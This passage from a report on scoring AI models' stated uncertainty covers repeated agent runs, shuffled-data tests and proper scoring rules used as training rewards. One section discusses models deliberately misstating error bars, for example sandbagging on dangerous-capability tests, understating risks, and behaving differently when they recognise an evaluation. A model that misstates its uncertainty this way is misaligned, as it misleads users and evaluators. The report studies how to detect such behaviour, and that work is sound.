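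This is stronger evidence of missing information than of overconfidence. If a reviewer has no idea whether a run was unusually positive, the right answer is 50, since on average half of the repeats will be more positive. A reviewer who always said 50 would be right on average but would give no information about any particular run, like the forecaster who always states the long-run climate. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because some repeats contained a leading hint while the supervisor's question mentioned only reasonable differences in the analysis.

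Repeating the analysis is therefore better than asking the agent about it. Five runs were enough to classify most of the data sets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. Even the spread of many runs may understate the uncertainty. On the soccer question, the conclusions of 29 human teams who analyzed the same data were spread more evenly across the scale than the agent's, which clustered around 70 and 40. Runs of one agent share its habits, so they cover fewer of the defensible analyses than independent people do.

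The shuffled data also make it easy to test error bars. Shuffling the outcome column makes the true effect of every other column on it zero, so a calibrated agent's 95% intervals should contain zero 95% of the time. Rewolinski and colleagues report that their agent sometimes found strong relationships in shuffled data, partly because it tried several statistical tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. An agent that does this will give intervals that exclude zero too often. For tasks with a nonzero answer, an evaluator can generate an artificial outcome from the real columns with known effects and added noise, as the study did to control the strength of the signal. The prompt then has to define exactly which effect to estimate, because the answer can depend on which variables the analysis controls for.

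Other kinds of self-report may carry more information than stated confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves on seven dimensions, including confidence, ability and the effort required. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. The measure was the probability that a correct answer gets a better rating than a wrong one, and the best dimension beat confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Part of this gain may come from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. The tasks had right and wrong answers, so it is an open question whether a high effort rating also goes with a larger numerical error.

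### Error bars that are wrong on purpose

A proper score gives a model a reason to report its estimates and uncertainties honestly only if the model aims to score well. A model with other aims could state wide error bars to seem less capable in a test of dangerous skills, or narrow ones so that a user accepts its work. It could also report a risk as lower than it expects and state a large uncertainty to hide the difference.

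If a model's stated uncertainty matches what its internal state implies but not the actual size of its errors, the model is honestly miscalibrated. If the stated uncertainty differs from what the internal state implies, the statement misrepresents what the model has computed. Every score in this report compares only the stated uncertainty with the actual errors, so a poor score cannot distinguish deliberate misstatement from honest miscalibration. This distinction matters in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was in fact unsure of.

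Rare misstatements of uncertainty are hard to detect in an average score, especially if they make the error bar wider. Suppose a model is calibrated on 980 of 1,000 estimates and states three times the right σ on the 20 that matter most. Its mean squared z falls from 1 to 0.98, a change well within the standard error of 0.045. If it instead understated σ threefold on those 20, the value would rise to 1.16, which is easy to detect. An evaluator should therefore score the high-stakes questions separately and include enough of them to detect miscalibration.

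If a model reports every risk slightly too low, the mean z over many estimates reveals the shift, just as the combined pull in HEP-Ex-Bench reveals a small shared bias.

Another test needs no reference values. The evaluator asks the same questions under two descriptions of the consequences, for example by saying in one version that a high estimate will lead to restrictions on the model. The stated σ should be the same in both versions, because the data and the model's knowledge are the same. If the ratio of the two σ values typically varies by about 30% from one question to the next, 100 questions are enough to detect an average change of roughly 10%. An evaluator could also include a system prompt that openly asks for narrower error bars than the data support. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert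 something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

All of these tests fail if the model recognises them and behaves differently elsewhere. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that such evaluation awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show about the model's general behaviour. Evaluators can partly address this by hiding questions with known answers in real work. They can also recompute the uncertainty from an agent's own data and code, which does not depend on the agent's honesty.

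### Scores as training rewards

A developer could also train models on these scores. The evidence so far concerns probabilities, not numerical estimates with error bars. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast yes-or-no news events. Each version had a different proper score as its reward. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965.

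The table shows results on the test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across ten groups. Lower is better in both columns.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta (2, 8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
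| Beta (8, 8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five versions beat the original model on both measures. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204 and a calibration error of zero. The improvement in Brier score is therefore better evidence of skill than the improvement in calibration.

The Beta (8, 8) reward did worst, although it is also a proper scoring rule. It barely changes between forecasts of 2% and 10%, for example, so it probably did little to improve the model's forecasts in that range. The logarithmic and Brier rewards led to nearly equal Brier scores but different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues estimate that the logarithmic reward mainly reduced random variation between forecasts, while the Brier reward mainly improved the model's use of information. This difference persisted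 when they repeated these two training runs with three random seeds, but the small differences in overall scores did not. They ran the training only once with each of the other rewards. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions.

Combining a calibration reward with a reward for correct answers needs more care. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone and 0.03 for one trained with the combined reward. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On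 other kinds of question, training on correctness alone made calibration worse than the original model's, while the combined reward improved it.

They also show that the logarithmic score would not work in place of the squared error. Suppose the best available answer has a probability p of being right, and the model honestly states q = p. The expected reward is then

with the squared error: p − p(1 − p) = p²

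with the logarithmic score: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected squared-error reward always rises with p, the chance that the model's best answer is right, so the model should give that answer. The expected logarithmic reward is −0.19 at p = 0.5 but 0 at p = 0, so a model that is only half sure would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence. The same is true whenever p is below about 0.65.

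A numerical estimate scored only by its stated distribution does not have this weakness, because the model cannot choose the true value. If the model states σ honestly, the expected logarithmic penalty is ln s + ½, where s is the typical error, so the model can lower it only by being more accurate. But the penalty has no lower limit as σ shrinks, so a model could earn enormous rewards in training by stating extremely narrow error bars on a few questions with leaked or rounded answers.

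Capping the penalty would make the score improper, as the example from the collider benchmark showed. Limiting what the model can state is safer. Turtel and colleagues restricted forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the worst logarithmic penalty at 6.9. The expected penalty rises steadily as a forecast moves away from the model's honest probability, so a model whose honest probability lies outside the limits still does best by stating the nearest permitted value. A minimum σ would work the same way for numerical estimates. It should be no larger than the precision the evaluators care about, since the reward cannot distinguish between values of σ below the minimum.

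Training on a score also makes it less useful as a test. A model that has learned how wide its intervals should be for one source of questions may not have learned to recognise when its estimates are unreliable. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of question out of training, and report results on them using a proper score other than the one used as the reward.
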